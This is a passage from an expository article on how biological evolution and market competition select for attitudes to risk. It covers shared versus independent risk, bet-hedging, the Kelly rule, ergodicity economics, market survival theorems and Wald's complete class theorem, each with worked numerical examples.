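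2. Take the logarithm of each average.
3. Average the logarithms, weighting each by the probability of its environment.

If r(s) is the average number of offspring in environment s, the type with the highest value of

p(s₁) × ln r(s₁) + p(s₂) × ln r(s₂) + …

takes over. Independent luck disappears in the first step, because it averages out across animals. Shared luck remains, and the logarithm penalises it.

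In a mixed case, 75% of bold animals might leave 4 offspring in good years and 25% in bad years, with the rest leaving 1. Each animal still has an even chance of leaving 4 or 1 overall.

| Bold animals' risk | Average offspring in good years | Average offspring in bad years | Growth per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Partly shared | 3.25 | 1.75 | 2.38 |
| Wholly shared | 4 | 1 | 2 |

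The cautious type, with growth of 2.2, loses in the first two cases and wins in the third. Yet an individual that takes the gamble has the same chances of having 4 offspring or 1 in all three. So no utility function based only on an animal's own number of offspring can always favor the option that selection favors.

When all risk is shared, each r(s) is the number of offspring that every animal of the type has in that environment, so the criterion is expected utility with the logarithm of offspring as the utility. Sinn (2003), in *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences*, proved that a type that maximises this quantity will almost certainly come to make up nearly the whole population.

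His proof uses the fact that growth factors multiply, so their logarithms add. In our example, the cautious type gains an average of 0.095 per generation on the logarithmic scale. After 100 generations its expected lead is 9.5, with a standard deviation of 6.9. After 1,000 generations the lead is 95 and the standard deviation is only 22. As in the long-run argument, the lead grows faster than the spread, so the chance that the bold type is still a serious rival shrinks towards zero. (Sinn assumes a limit on the variance of the numbers of offspring, although the proof needs one on the variance of their logarithms.)

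Zhang, Brennan and Lo (2014), in *The origin of risk aversion*, reach a similar conclusion from a model in which animals choose between two actions. Selection produces risk aversion if reproductive risk is correlated across individuals, and risk neutrality if it isn't. They also find that other statistical patterns of risk produce other utility functions.

Because of this result, Sinn expects people, animals and even plants to satisfy the independence axiom, and suggests that Allais's cases may matter only in the unnatural setting of a laboratory. Okasha objects that the logarithmic result holds only in the special case where risk is purely shared. Sinn himself says that individuals can be fairly risk-neutral about independent risks if many others carry the same genes. But an animal that used the logarithm of the number of offspring for shared risks and the number itself for independent ones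 would not have a single utility function for offspring.

### Why toss a coin?

Suppose wet and dry years are equally likely. Option A yields 4 offspring in wet years and 0.5 in dry ones, and option B yields the reverse. A type that always chooses the same option, whether A or B, grows by a factor of √(4 × 0.5), or about 1.41, per year.

Members of a third type each toss a coin to choose between A and B. In a wet year, half of them have 4 offspring and half have 0.5, an average of 2.25. The average is the same in a dry year. After ten years this type has grown about 3,300-fold, while the other two have typically grown 32-fold.

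An expected utility maximiser can't strictly prefer the coin toss. If A and B both have expected utility u, tossing a coin between them has expected utility ½u + ½u = u. She may be willing to toss the coin, but she has no reason to prefer it to choosing A. The individual animal gains nothing from tossing the coin either, since its chances of 4 or 0.5 offspring remain even.

The benefit comes from the animals making different choices in the same year, so each must toss its own coin. If one toss decided for all of them, the whole type would choose A in some years and B in others, and its growth would fall back to 1.41.

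Coin tossing can help even when one option is safe. The cautious type outgrows the type that always gambles, but a type that gambles 31% of the time outgrows both. It averages 2.75 offspring in good years and 1.83 in bad ones, so it grows about 2.25-fold per generation, slightly more than the cautious type's 2.2-fold.

Robson describes two biological examples. In one, William Cooper and Robert Kaplan imagined animals whose fur either turns white for the winter or stays dark. In the extreme case, white animals survive only snowy winters and dark ones survive only clear winters. A type that always has the same colour will therefore eventually die out, while a type that randomises always has survivors.

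In this extreme case, the best share of white animals equals the probability of snow. If 70% of winters are snowy, 70% of the animals should turn white. Each animal then has a 58% chance of surviving (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 70% if it were certain to turn white. Selection here favours a strategy that makes each animal less likely to survive the winter.

Theodore Bergstrom gives the example of squirrels that gather nuts. A squirrel that stores enough for a long winter spends more time exposed to danger, so it has only a 1/2 chance of surviving the autumn. One that stores enough only for a short winter has a 3/4 chance, but it starves if the winter is long. If one winter in ten is long, the best type is one whose members each have a 30% chance of storing enough for a long winter. The geometric mean of its yearly survival rate is about 58%, against 50% for a type whose members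 always store enough for a long winter. A type whose members never store enough for a long winter dies out in the first one.

Biologists call such strategies bet-hedging. According to *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited*, they originally proposed the idea to explain why some seeds of annual plants don't germinate in a given year. But variation within a species doesn't by itself show that selection favoured randomising. *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations* reports that researchers often invoke bet-hedging without checking whether the variation makes the type's growth steadier while lowering its ordinary average. Bergstrom's squirrels would pass this test. On average 62% of them survive a year, compared with 67.5% for squirrels that always store for a short winter.

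Which strategy is best also depends on the aim. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* shows that the strategy with the lowest probability of extinction needn't be the one with the highest geometric mean.

### When the worse gamble wins

Robson found that shared risk can even lead selection to favour a gamble that looks worse to any individual who wants more offspring. Okasha presents his example:

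- **Shared gamble:** one coin toss decides whether everyone has 9 offspring or everyone has 1.
- **Independent gamble:** each individual tosses its own coin and has 8.5 offspring or 1.

For an individual, the shared gamble stochastically dominates the independent one, which means it offers at least as good a chance of reaching any given number of offspring and a better chance for some numbers, such as 9. Every expected utility maximiser who prefers more offspring to fewer must therefore choose the shared gamble. But a type that takes it grows only 3-fold per generation, the geometric mean of 9 and 1, while a type that takes the independent gamble grows 4.75-fold.

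Okasha argues that evolution fits better with non-expected utility theories than with expected utility theory, which many writers had expected it to support. Economists developed non-expected utility theories partly to account for choices like those Allais described, and many of these theories replace the probabilities in the expected utility formula with other weights. The biologist John McNamara showed that the fittest type also maximises a weighted average of offspring. The weight of each environment is proportional to its probability divided by the population's average number of offspring there, so bad years get more weight than their probabilities alone would give them.

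In the population that gambles 31% of the time, the averages are 2.75 in good years and 1.83 in bad ones, so the formula gives good years a weight of 40% and bad years 60%. The gamble is then worth 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2, the same as the safe option, so neither should become more common.

Okasha also sees a parallel with Allais's view that disliking risk is different from getting less utility from each extra dollar. An animal may avoid a risky feeding place because each extra unit of food adds fewer offspring than the last. But selection can favour the safe place even when offspring are proportional to food, because variation in offspring number slows a type's growth when its members share that variation. In expected utility theory, the curvature of the utility function has to represent both kinds of caution.

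Okasha left open whether evolution could explain the particular ways people depart from expected utility in experiments. *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* addresses part of this question. It compares strategies with the same average fertility but different variances, and finds that fitness maximisers in fluctuating environments act as if they overweighted bad outcomes. This behaviour matches one well-known non-expected utility theory, in which an outcome's weight depends on its rank from worst to best.

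### Offspring relative to everyone else's

Okasha explains that the economist Philip Curry, drawing on work by McNamara and Alan Grafen, kept expected utility by making each individual's utility depend on its relative number of offspring. This is its own number of offspring divided by the population's average in the same year. H. Allen Orr has also related utility to relative fitness.

Under this rule, 4 offspring are worth less in a year when everyone else has 4 too. We can apply it to the gamble between 4 and 1, with 2.2 as the safe option:

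| Share of the population that gambles | Expected relative offspring from gambling | Expected relative offspring from playing safe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 1 |
| 31% | 1 | 1 |
| All | 1 | 1.38 |

If everyone else gambles, for example, a safe animal has 2.2 ÷ 4 = 0.55 times the average number of offspring in good years and 2.2 times the average in bad years, so its expected value is about 1.38. When one option has a higher expected value, the population would grow faster if slightly more of its members took it. This holds for small shifts but not necessarily for everyone switching, since a type that always gambles grows only 2-fold. Individuals who maximise expected relative offspring will settle at the mixture that grows fastest, with 31% gambling.

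This doesn't refute Robson's mathematics because, as Okasha points out, Robson and Curry describe different prizes. The fittest choices violate expected utility theory if a prize is a number of offspring, but satisfy it if a prize is that number relative to the population average. An outside observer can still measure utility after this change, because she can count the whole population's offspring as well as one animal's.

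The drawback is that utility then depends on what others do. A gamble that offers an animal the same chances is worth taking in a population of cautious animals but not in a population of bold ones. To choose correctly, an animal would have to keep track of how all the others were doing, which Okasha thinks is probably impossible for most organisms. Evolution may therefore have produced creatures that care about their own offspring, or about food and sex, even though caring about relative numbers would have been better. We should then expect some violations of expected utility theory.

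### A population with varied attitudes to risk

Heller and Nehama (2023), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, propose a way to get the benefits of coin tossing without coins or knowledge of others. Individuals who differ in how cautious they are will make different choices when they face the same options. A single gene could produce the whole range of attitudes, so the lucky and unlucky individuals in any year would have the same gene.

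Their theorem gives the best way to split a population between a safe option and a shared gamble. Everyone should play safe if the safe option is at least as good as the gamble's expected number of offspring, which is 2.5 in our example. Everyone should gamble if the safe option is no better than the gamble's harmonic mean, which is the reciprocal of the average of 1/4 and 1/1, or 1.6. If the safe option is between 1.6 and 2.5, some should gamble and others should play safe. The boldest member of the ideal population therefore values the gamble at 2.5, and the most cautious at 1.6.

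The ideal preferences of those in between don't fit expected utility theory, but Heller and Nehama found a close approximation that does. They use a standard measure of risk aversion, where 0 means risk neutrality, 1 means logarithmic utility, and 2 matches the harmonic mean. If members are spread evenly from 0 to 2, about 30% of them will take our gamble, which is almost exactly the best share.

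They also simulated 10.7 million choices between a randomly generated safe option and a shared gamble:

| Population | Growth lost compared with the ideal |
|---|---|
| Everyone risk-neutral | 7.7% |
| Everyone uses logarithmic utility | 2.1% |
| Risk aversion spread evenly from 0 to 2 | 0.14% |

Sinn's logarithmic type is thus the best only if everyone in a type must make the same choice. A gain of about 2% per generation adds up quickly, but Heller and Nehama suspect that eliminating the last 0.14% would take more brainpower than it is worth.

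The cited evidence is a study of life insurance in which about 80% of people had risk aversion between 0 and 2. This is weak support, because the study was about money rather than offspring, and people could differ in caution for many other reasons. The model also assumes that everyone is risk-neutral about independent risk. People in the model avoid tossing coins, but their choices still conflict with expected utility over their own offspring, because they need one utility function for shared gambles and another for independent ones.

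### Does it matter how time passes?

In all these models, time is divided into generations. In *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* (2017), Roberto Robatto and Balázs Szentes instead let births and deaths happen continuously and found that the difference between shared and independent risk can disappear.

Over a very short period, few animals give birth or die, so a population's growth factor is always close to 1. The geometric mean of such factors is almost the same as their ordinary average. For 1.001 and 1.003, the two differ by less than one part in a million. So if the weather only changes the rates of birth and death, selection favours ordinary expected utility maximisers with the same attitude to both kinds of risk.

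Robatto and Szentes treat natural disasters separately, because a disaster reduces the population suddenly. If each animal has its own 50% chance of dying in a flood, about half of a large population survives, but if a single coin toss decides whether they all die, there is a 50% chance that none survive. For disasters, they agree with Robson that selection favours more caution about shared risk and that the resulting choices don't maximise expected utility.

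The continuous model also assumes that animals of every age have the same rates of birth and death. Robson and Robalino report that Robson and Larry Samuelson replied by showing that the difference between the two kinds of risk generally returns once these rates depend on age. If every animal reproduces at one particular age, the continuous model gives essentially the same results as counting generations. Independent risk usually does better, but not always. Since most animals can't reproduce until some time after birth, the original result probably applies to them at least in part.

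Offspring can also tend to share their parents' luck. *Evolution, Heritable Risk, and Skewness Loving* (2020) finds that this kind of risk leads to even faster growth than independent risk. Suppose each young bold animal has a 90% chance of sharing its parent's luck. Lucky parents have more offspring, most of whom are lucky too, so the bold type eventually grows about 3.6-fold per generation, compared with 2.5-fold under independent risk.

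### Do people treat shared risk differently?

If Robson is right, people may have inherited a particular dislike of shared risk. Robson and Robalino describe an experiment in which Ryan Oprea and Robalino looked for this dislike. Each subject stacked up to 50 boxes, and a laser then fired at a random height. The subject earned a fixed amount for each box if the laser missed the stack and nothing if it hit. A risk-neutral person would stack 25 boxes, but people who played alone stacked 19.5 on average.

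In one version, the subject's choice also set the stacks of 30 other people, and the same laser shot applied to everyone. Subjects took less risk than when they played alone, even though their own chances were the same. The drop was about as large as the usual difference in risk aversion between men and women. Subjects may only have been reluctant to gamble on behalf of others, so in another version each subject chose only for herself but shared the laser shot with 30 others. Subjects were again more cautious. The extra caution disappeared when the researchers hung the subject's stack from the ceiling, so that she tended to win when the others lost.

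Someone who maximises the expected utility of her own payoff would make the same choice every time. The results therefore suggest that people care about how their luck relates to other people's. They are less direct evidence for the evolutionary explanation, because the theory concerns risks shared by a large population, and 30 other people in a laboratory have almost no effect on that population's average. Robson and Robalino suggest that people may apply a rule of thumb that evolved for larger groups.

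*To maximize or randomize?* uses a similar idea to explain a common mistake called probability matching. If a light is red 70% of the time and green otherwise, many people guess red about 70% of the time. This makes them right about 58% of the time, while always guessing red would make them right 70% of the time. The figures are the same as for the animals that turn white in 70% of winters. According to this explanation, people apply a habit that suited shared risks to bets whose outcomes are independent, partly because they can't always tell the two apart. But Oprea and Robalino's subjects behaved differently when they could see that others shared their risk.

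## What do betting and markets select for?

Markets can select among firms because firms can run out of money. In the 1950s several economists used this fact to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit. Critics had objected that managers lack the information and tools to make the necessary calculations. Armen Alchian replied in 1950 that how managers reason makes no difference, because firms survive if they make profits and disappear if they make losses. In 1953 Milton Friedman added that a firm whose behaviour happens to maximise profit will have the money to expand, while others will shrink unless somebody keeps funding them. On this view, a baker who sets her prices by habit can be an as-if maximiser of profit. If her habits suit her costs and customers, she will stay in business, and an economist can predict her prices without asking how she chose them.

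Blume and Easley (2007) explain in *Market Competition and Selection* that Alchian claimed less than Friedman. Alchian wrote that, as in a race, "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all ..." A firm only has to do better than its actual rivals, who may all be far from maximizing profit.

Paul Cootner argued similarly in 1964 that investors who forecast share prices better than average will grow richer, so their forecasts will increasingly influence prices and bring prices closer to the shares' true values. In all these arguments, money takes the place of offspring, so who survives depends on how money grows, and gambling is the simplest case.

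### The Kelly rule

Suppose a fair coin pays back three times the stake on heads and nothing on tails. Someone who bets everything each time will almost certainly be ruined, but she could bet a fixed fraction f of her wealth instead. Heads then multiplies her wealth by 1 − f + 3f, or 1 + 2f, and tails multiplies it by 1 − f. In a long series about half the tosses land heads, so her typical growth factor per toss is the geometric mean, as it is for a population that shares the same risk:

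√((1 + 2f)(1 − f)) = √(1 + f − 2f²)

The expression under the root has a slope of 1 − 4f, so it is largest when f is 1/4. Her wealth then typically grows by a factor of √1.125 per toss, or about 6%.

| Share of wealth bet | Typical growth per toss | £1 after 100 tosses with 50 heads | Expected value of £1 after 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.9% | £47 | £132 |
| 25% | 6.1% | £361 | £130,000 |
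| 50% | 0% | £1 | £4.9 billion |
| 75% | −21% | almost nothing | £68 trillion |

If she bets half her wealth each time, it either doubles or halves, so it typically doesn't grow. If she bets more than half, she typically loses money, even though the bet is heavily in her favour.

Gamblers call the growth-maximising fraction the Kelly rule. John Kelly derived it from communication theory in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), by considering a gambler who receives tips over a noisy line. If she can bet at even money on a fair coin and the tips are right 80% of the time, she should bet 60% of her wealth on each tip. Her wealth then typically doubles about every 3.6 bets. Kelly showed that at fair odds the maximum growth rate equals the rate at which the line transmits information, which here is about 0.28 bits per tip.

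The rule can be uncomfortable to follow. Someone who bets a quarter of her wealth on each toss of the triple-paying coin still has about a 4% chance of having less than she started with after 100 tosses. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections* (Ziemba 2016) lists extremely large bets among the rule's bad properties. For example, the rule recommends betting 98% of one's wealth at even money on an event with a 99% chance.

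### Does growth replace utility?

The logarithm of the geometric mean is

½ ln(1 + 2f) + ½ ln(1 − f)

This is also the expected utility of a single bet for someone whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth, so she should bet a quarter of her wealth even if she will never bet again. An observer who sees only the size of her bets can't tell whether she has logarithmic utility or wants her money to grow as fast as possible.

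People with other utility functions should bet differently. Suppose someone's utility is the square root of her wealth. She maximises expected utility by betting half her wealth on every toss, however many tosses remain. Over 100 tosses, a rival who bets a quarter has about a 96% chance of ending up richer than she does. But betting half gives her more than four times the expected utility of betting a quarter, and this advantage grows with the number of tosses. Paul Samuelson made the general point in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (reprinted in 2011). He accepted that the growth rule makes it "virtually certain" that someone will end up with more wealth in a long series, but denied that this makes it the best rule for everyone, even approximately.

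Defenders of the rule answer that some of its advantages don't depend on anyone's utility. Ziemba mentions that it gives the highest median wealth and reaches distant targets in the shortest time. The essay *Kelly isn’t (just) about logarithmic utility* makes a similar case. These are good reasons to follow the rule for someone who wants those things, but the woman with square-root utility doesn't want the highest median.

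The physicist Ole Peters proposes replacing utility with growth. His programme, ergodicity economics, is named after the condition under which an average over possible outcomes equals an average over time. His standard example is a coin that adds 50% to a person's wealth on heads and removes 40% on tails. Expected wealth grows by 5% per toss, but one head and one tail multiply wealth by 0.9, so a person's wealth typically shrinks by about 5% per toss. In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018, revised September 2026), Peters and Adamou argue that the average over possible outcomes is irrelevant to someone who will live through only one series of tosses. Their 2025 textbook starts from the same coin, according to the Santa Fe Institute, and *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* (2025) applies their concepts to games between several players.

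Peters and Adamou prove that maximising expected utility is the same as maximising growth when a person's utility function matches the way her wealth changes. If gains and losses add to her wealth, as wages do for someone without savings, the matching utility is wealth itself. If they multiply her wealth, as investment returns do, the matching utility is the logarithm of wealth. Square-root utility matches an intermediate case, in which fluctuations grow with wealth but less than proportionally. This view would be a third-person account of utility for money, because an observer could work out which utility function someone ought to have from her finances, without asking what she prefers.

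Economists have mostly been hostile. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility theory covers choices made only once, so it needs no assumption about averages over time. They also give an example in which choosing the higher average growth rate is a bad idea. Someone has $10,000 and faces three rounds of one of two processes. The first divides her wealth by 1,000 every round, so she ends up with less than a cent. The second multiplies it by 10 every round, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance that it divides her wealth by 10²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. The first process has the higher average growth rate, because growth is measured by the logarithm of wealth, and on that scale the second's unlikely loss is large enough to outweigh its likely gains. But the second process gives her a more than 99.9% chance of ending up with $10 million.

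Peters and Adamou could answer that their criterion applies over a long enough time, and that the disaster would almost certainly happen within 100,000 rounds. But then growth needn't matter to someone with only three rounds. Applying the criterion to a one-shot decision also raises the reference class problem again, because someone would have to say what counts as repeating the decision and whether the outcomes would add or multiply.

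In *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, Toda (2023) objects that the programme adds little to Kelly's work and doesn't say how a person should divide her spending between youth, middle age and retirement. In a standard model of investment, growth maximisation prescribes the same share of risky assets for everyone, while expected utility theory divides that share by the investor's risk aversion. If the growth-maximising share is 80%, expected utility theory prescribes 40% for an investor whose risk aversion is 2. Toda also complains that the programme has produced few testable predictions.

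Ergodicity economics predicts that people should be more cautious when gains and losses multiply their wealth than when they add to or subtract from it. Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2019), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, found this in an experiment, where participants' caution came close to the level that maximises growth. Doctor and his co-authors criticised the analysis. Each participant made 312 choices under each condition, and only ten of these, drawn at random, counted towards a single final payment, but the researchers treated every choice as if it paid out on its own. Compounding is also harder to judge than adding, and people tend to avoid gambles they can't assess, which could explain some of the caution.

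Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2024), in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, used a new design and announced their analysis in advance. They too found that people were more cautious when changes were multiplicative. But differences between participants persisted under both conditions, so circumstances don't seem to fully determine a person's attitude to risk.

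### Wealth shares and Bayes' rule

So far the odds have been fixed, but in a market they depend on what other people bet. Suppose two bettors start with £50 each and stake everything on every toss, dividing their money between heads and tails in proportion to their beliefs. The optimist is 80% confident of heads and the sceptic 50%. After each toss, they split the whole pool in proportion to what each staked on the winning side.

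On the first toss, the optimist puts £40 on heads and £10 on tails, and the sceptic puts £25 on each. Of the £100 in the pool, £65 is on heads. If the coin lands heads, the optimist receives 40/65 of the pool, or £61.54, and the sceptic receives £38.46.

Bayes' rule gives the same numbers. Imagine a statistician who considers two hypotheses equally likely, that the chance of heads is 80% and that it is 50%. After one head, her probability for the first is

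(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.40 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 61.5%

Each bettor's share of the wealth corresponds to the statistician's probability for that bettor's hypothesis. The 65% of the pool bet on heads corresponds to her probability that the next toss will land heads. Blume and Easley therefore write in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008) that "the market is a Bayesian learner", although neither bettor's beliefs change.

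Every head multiplies the sceptic's wealth relative to the optimist's by 0.5/0.8, and every tail multiplies it by 0.5/0.2. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the ratio is

(0.5/0.8)⁶⁰ × (0.5/0.2)⁴⁰ ≈ 4,700

The sceptic now holds about 4,700 times as much as the optimist. This calculation uses only their beliefs and the record of actual tosses, whose order makes no difference. It doesn't require knowing the coin's true probability or imagining how further tosses would have landed.

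The record also determines who would have done best among bettors who never change how they divide their stakes. It is the bettor whose belief equals the actual relative frequency. A third bettor who had started with £50 and put 60% on heads each time would now have about 7.5 times as much as the sceptic. Finite frequentists wanted to define probability as this frequency, but here it is only the belief of the bettor who made the most money.

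Following the Kelly rule also means betting in proportion to belief when people can bet on every outcome. Suppose a gambler with the triple-paying coin can also bet on tails, which returns 1.5 times the stake. If she puts half her wealth on each side, she has 1.5 times her wealth after heads and 0.75 times after tails. Betting a quarter on heads and keeping the rest gives the same results. Toda (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Nonergodicity, and Wealth Inequality*, credits Mark Rubinstein with deriving the rule for markets in 1976, including the result that prices are an average of people's beliefs, weighted by their wealth.

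### Who survives in a complete market?

Most investors don't have logarithmic utility, and they spend some of their money. Alvaro Sandroni in 2000 and Lawrence Blume and David Easley in 2006 proved that markets can still select for accurate beliefs. Their results require a complete market, where people can bet on everything that might happen. Traders must also be equally patient, and the economy's total resources must stay within fixed limits. Under these conditions, if at least one trader has correct beliefs, wealth and prices will eventually reflect them with probability 1.

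Because of the law of large numbers, the optimist is certain that heads will make up about 80% of a very long series. She is therefore willing to trade her wealth in any series with about 60% heads for more wealth in the series she expects. If the true probability of heads is 60%, she has given up her wealth in the kind of series that actually occurs.

Blume and Easley measure how far a belief b is from the true probability p by

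D = p × ln(p/b) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − b))

If p is 0.6, D is about 0.105 for the optimist and 0.020 for the sceptic. Each trader's survival index is the logarithm of her discount factor, a measure of her patience, minus her D. In their model with independent events, every trader whose index is below the highest vanishes. A trader's attitude to risk doesn't affect her index.

Patience can make up for bad forecasts. With logarithmic utility, the discount factor is the share of wealth a trader saves each period. If the optimist saves 99% and the sceptic 90%, their indices are about −0.115 and −0.125, so the optimist takes over and prices come to reflect her mistaken belief. If both are equally patient and nobody else is trading, the sceptic takes over because, like Alchian's firms, he only has to do better than his actual competitors. Prices then settle at 50%, although the true probability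 is 60%.

Sometimes no trader wins because the traders' beliefs are equally far from the truth. This happens if a coin is fair and two equally patient traders put the probability of heads at 40% and 60%. With logarithmic utility, their relative wealth depends only on the difference between the numbers of heads and tails. When heads are ten ahead, the second trader has 58 times as much as the first, and when tails are ten ahead, the reverse is true. Each will hold almost all the wealth infinitely often, so the price will keep swinging between 40% and 60%.

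These theorems assume that events have true probabilities, which the calculation from the record didn't need. They also assume that traders' beliefs don't affect those probabilities. *Market Selection with an Endogenous State* (Norman 2020) describes two traders who each give a different outcome a 60% chance. The outcome that the wealth-weighted average belief favours has a 60% chance of happening. Whoever gets ahead early therefore becomes the more accurate forecaster and will usually end up with all the wealth.

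Toda examines a related model by Jean-Philippe Bouchaud and Roger Farmer, in which an event's probability equals the population's average belief. Newborn traders with random beliefs keep replacing those who die, so disagreement never ends. Bouchaud and Farmer had reported that median wealth was 39% of the average. Toda found that they had averaged each family's wealth over time before comparing families. On a single date, the median was only about 0.5% of the average. Betting on different beliefs can produce extreme inequality without the market settling on anyone's belief.

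### Selection among rules

The survival theorems assume that traders satisfy Savage's axioms and therefore maximise expected utility. The theorems explain which beliefs survive among such traders, but not why anyone maximises expected utility. Calling the traders Bayesian also rules out very little, because Blume and Easley prove that any rule for forecasting the next event from earlier ones can be reproduced by updating some initial beliefs by Bayes' rule.

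In 1992 they had studied a more general kind of selection, in which a trader could follow any rule for saving and investing, whether or not it maximised anything. If a single trader's rule makes her share of total wealth grow faster on average than any other rule would, she eventually owns everything. One rule that does this is to save at least as large a share of one's wealth as anyone else does and divide the investment according to the true probabilities. An observer could describe a trader who follows this rule as having correct beliefs and logarithmic utility.

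But many other expected utility maximisers don't invest this way, and people whose rules fit no utility function can drive them out. For example, the woman with square-root utility bets half her wealth on the triple-paying coin, and someone who bets a fifth of his out of superstition will almost certainly end up richer than her. The later theorems could ignore attitudes to risk because their traders choose how much to save as well as what to bet on, in an economy whose resources can't grow without limit.

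In 2008 Scott Condie studied whether markets select against another kind of trader, cautious ones who consider several sets of probabilities possible and prepare for the worst of them. When the economy as a whole faces risk, expected utility maximisers with correct beliefs drive the cautious traders out, provided the true probabilities are well inside the range the cautious traders consider. When the economy as a whole faces no risk, cautious traders can survive by avoiding all risk themselves, but they don't affect prices in the long run.

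Brad De Long and three colleagues proposed another way for badly informed traders to survive. These traders take too much risk, which can give them higher expected returns. Most will do badly, but a lucky few might grow rich fast enough for the group to prosper. Blume and Easley reply that this works only if there are infinitely many traders.

Peters's coin shows why. If 1,000 people each toss their own coin, their expected total wealth grows by 5% per round. But after 1,000 rounds, there is about an 87% chance that none of them will have as much as they started with. Bold animals with independent risks did much better because each of a lucky animal's offspring takes its own gamble, whereas a lucky trader stakes his whole fortune on the next toss.

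### Firms and incomplete markets

Friedman's argument about firms needs more conditions than he gave it. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter showed that it works if prices are fixed, all firms have the same technology and they expand by reinvesting their profits. But prices change as some firms grow and others shrink, and this can change which firms are profitable. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, found that selection still favours profit maximisers if firms can't raise money from investors, but that the economy needn't become efficient. If firms can raise money, selection may not even favour profit maximisers. Tjalling Koopmans had already argued in 1957 that economists who believe in selection should model it directly instead of assuming its result.

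Profits are also uncertain, and maximising their expected value can bankrupt a firm. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner considered firms that maximise the expected value of their dividends, giving less weight to later ones. Such a firm never keeps more than a certain amount of cash, because beyond that point its owners would rather have the money now. Suppose the limit is £5 million and the firm has a 30% chance of losing £1 million in any quarter, independently of other quarters. Five losses in a row have a probability of only about 0.24%, but sooner or later they will happen and bankrupt the firm. Firms that keep more cash than their owners would like can have a chance of surviving forever. Dutta and Radner concluded that after a long time, practically all surviving firms will be ones that didn't maximise profits.

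Accurate investors can disappear too if the market is incomplete. In an example by Blume and Easley, two traders save for the future by buying the same asset, which will double their money. One knows this, while the other always expects it to triple his money and therefore saves more. They start with equal wealth, but after ten periods the accurate trader has less than 2% of their combined wealth. She knows the other trader is wrong but can't bet against him, because the asset is the only thing she can buy. In a similar example by Blume and Easley, adding the missing bets makes the mistaken trader disappear instead.

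## Must whatever survives selection maximise expected utility?

Selection can favour animals that toss coins over expected utility maximisers, and a market can ruin its best-informed trader. These results depend on details, such as who shares a risk and which bets people can make. Some writers have looked for a more general argument with two steps:

1. Selection removes agents that choose dominated options. One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one, so a rival can switch to it and lose nothing.
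2. An observer can describe any agent that never chooses a dominated option as maximising expected utility.

If both steps are right, whatever survives selection, whether an animal, a firm or a computer program, behaves as if it maximises expected utility. The second step relies on the complete class theorem, which Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s.

### The complete class theorem

Suppose the world is in one of two states, and someone who doesn't know which must choose among five options:

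| Option | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 5 |
| D | 3 | 2 |
| E | 1 | 4 |

B dominates D, because it pays 1 more in both states. No single option dominates any of the others.

We can rank the options by their weighted totals, giving state 1 a weight w between 0 and 1 and state 2 the weight 1 − w. B's total is 4w + 3(1 − w), which equals 3 + w. A's total is 6w, so B does at least as well as A when w is 3/5 or less. C's total is 5 − 5w, so B does at least as well as C when w is 1/3 or more. B is therefore best when w is between 1/3 and 3/5, while C is best below that range and A is best above it.

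D is never best, because B's total is always 1 higher. E is never best either, although no single option dominates it. E's total is 4 − 3w, which is higher than B's only if w is below 1/4 and higher than C's only if w is above 1/2.

This is because a mixture of B and C dominates E. If the chooser uses a random device to pick B with probability 40% and C with probability 60%, her average payoff is 1.6 in state 1 and 4.2 in state 2, compared with 1 and 4 from E.

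Wald's theorem generalises this example. With finitely many states and options, and with mixtures allowed, an option is undominated if and only if it has the highest weighted total for some positive weights that add up to 1. These weights obey the probability axioms, and the weighted total is the expected utility formula with the weights in place of probabilities.

One half of the proof shows that an option with the highest total for some positive weights is not dominated. If an alternative did better in one state and no worse in the other, its total would be higher, which is a contradiction. The weights have to be positive because a loss in a state with no weight doesn't lower the total. For example, an option that paid −1 in state 1 and 5 in state 2 would tie with C if state 1 had no weight, even though C dominates it.

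The other half uses geometry. We can plot each option as a point, with its payoff in state 1 measured across and its payoff in state 2 measured upwards. The options and their mixtures fill an area, and the undominated ones lie along its upper right edge, which runs from C to B and then from B to A. Every point on this edge has a straight line through it that touches the area without cutting into it, and the line's slope gives the weights. B is at a corner, so many such lines pass through it. The steepest runs along the edge to A, falling 3 units for every 2 across, which gives weights of 3/5 and 2/5. The shallowest runs along the edge to C, falling 1 unit for every 2 across, which gives weights of 1/3 and 2/3. E lies inside the area, so every line through it cuts into the area.

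The theorem takes the payoffs as given and values a mixture in each state at its average payoff there. Someone who wanted to be sure of getting something in state 1 might prefer E to the mixture, because E always yields 1 there and the mixture yields nothing 60% of the time. So the theorem already assumes that people should maximise expected utility when they know the probabilities, as with a random device, and it adds only the weights on the states.

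### What the weights mean

An observer who sees someone choose B can't tell which weight between 1/3 and 3/5 to attribute to her. Seeing more of her choices would narrow the range, but the proof doesn't connect the weights with how often the states occur or with what she believes. She may have picked B because it is the only option that gives at least 3 in every state.

We can make the example third-personal by treating the payoffs as numbers of offspring and assuming that all the animals face the same state in each generation. A mixture is then a type of animal whose members make different choices. In a large population, the type multiplies in each generation by its members' average payoff.

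Selection removes D and E whatever the probabilities of the states. In state 1, animals that choose B leave 4/3 as many offspring as those that choose D, and in state 2 they leave 3/2 as many. So after ten generations, the ratio of B-choosers to D-choosers has grown by a factor of at least (4/3)¹⁰, or about 18, whichever states have occurred. Similarly, the type that splits 40 to 60 between B and C outgrows E in both states.

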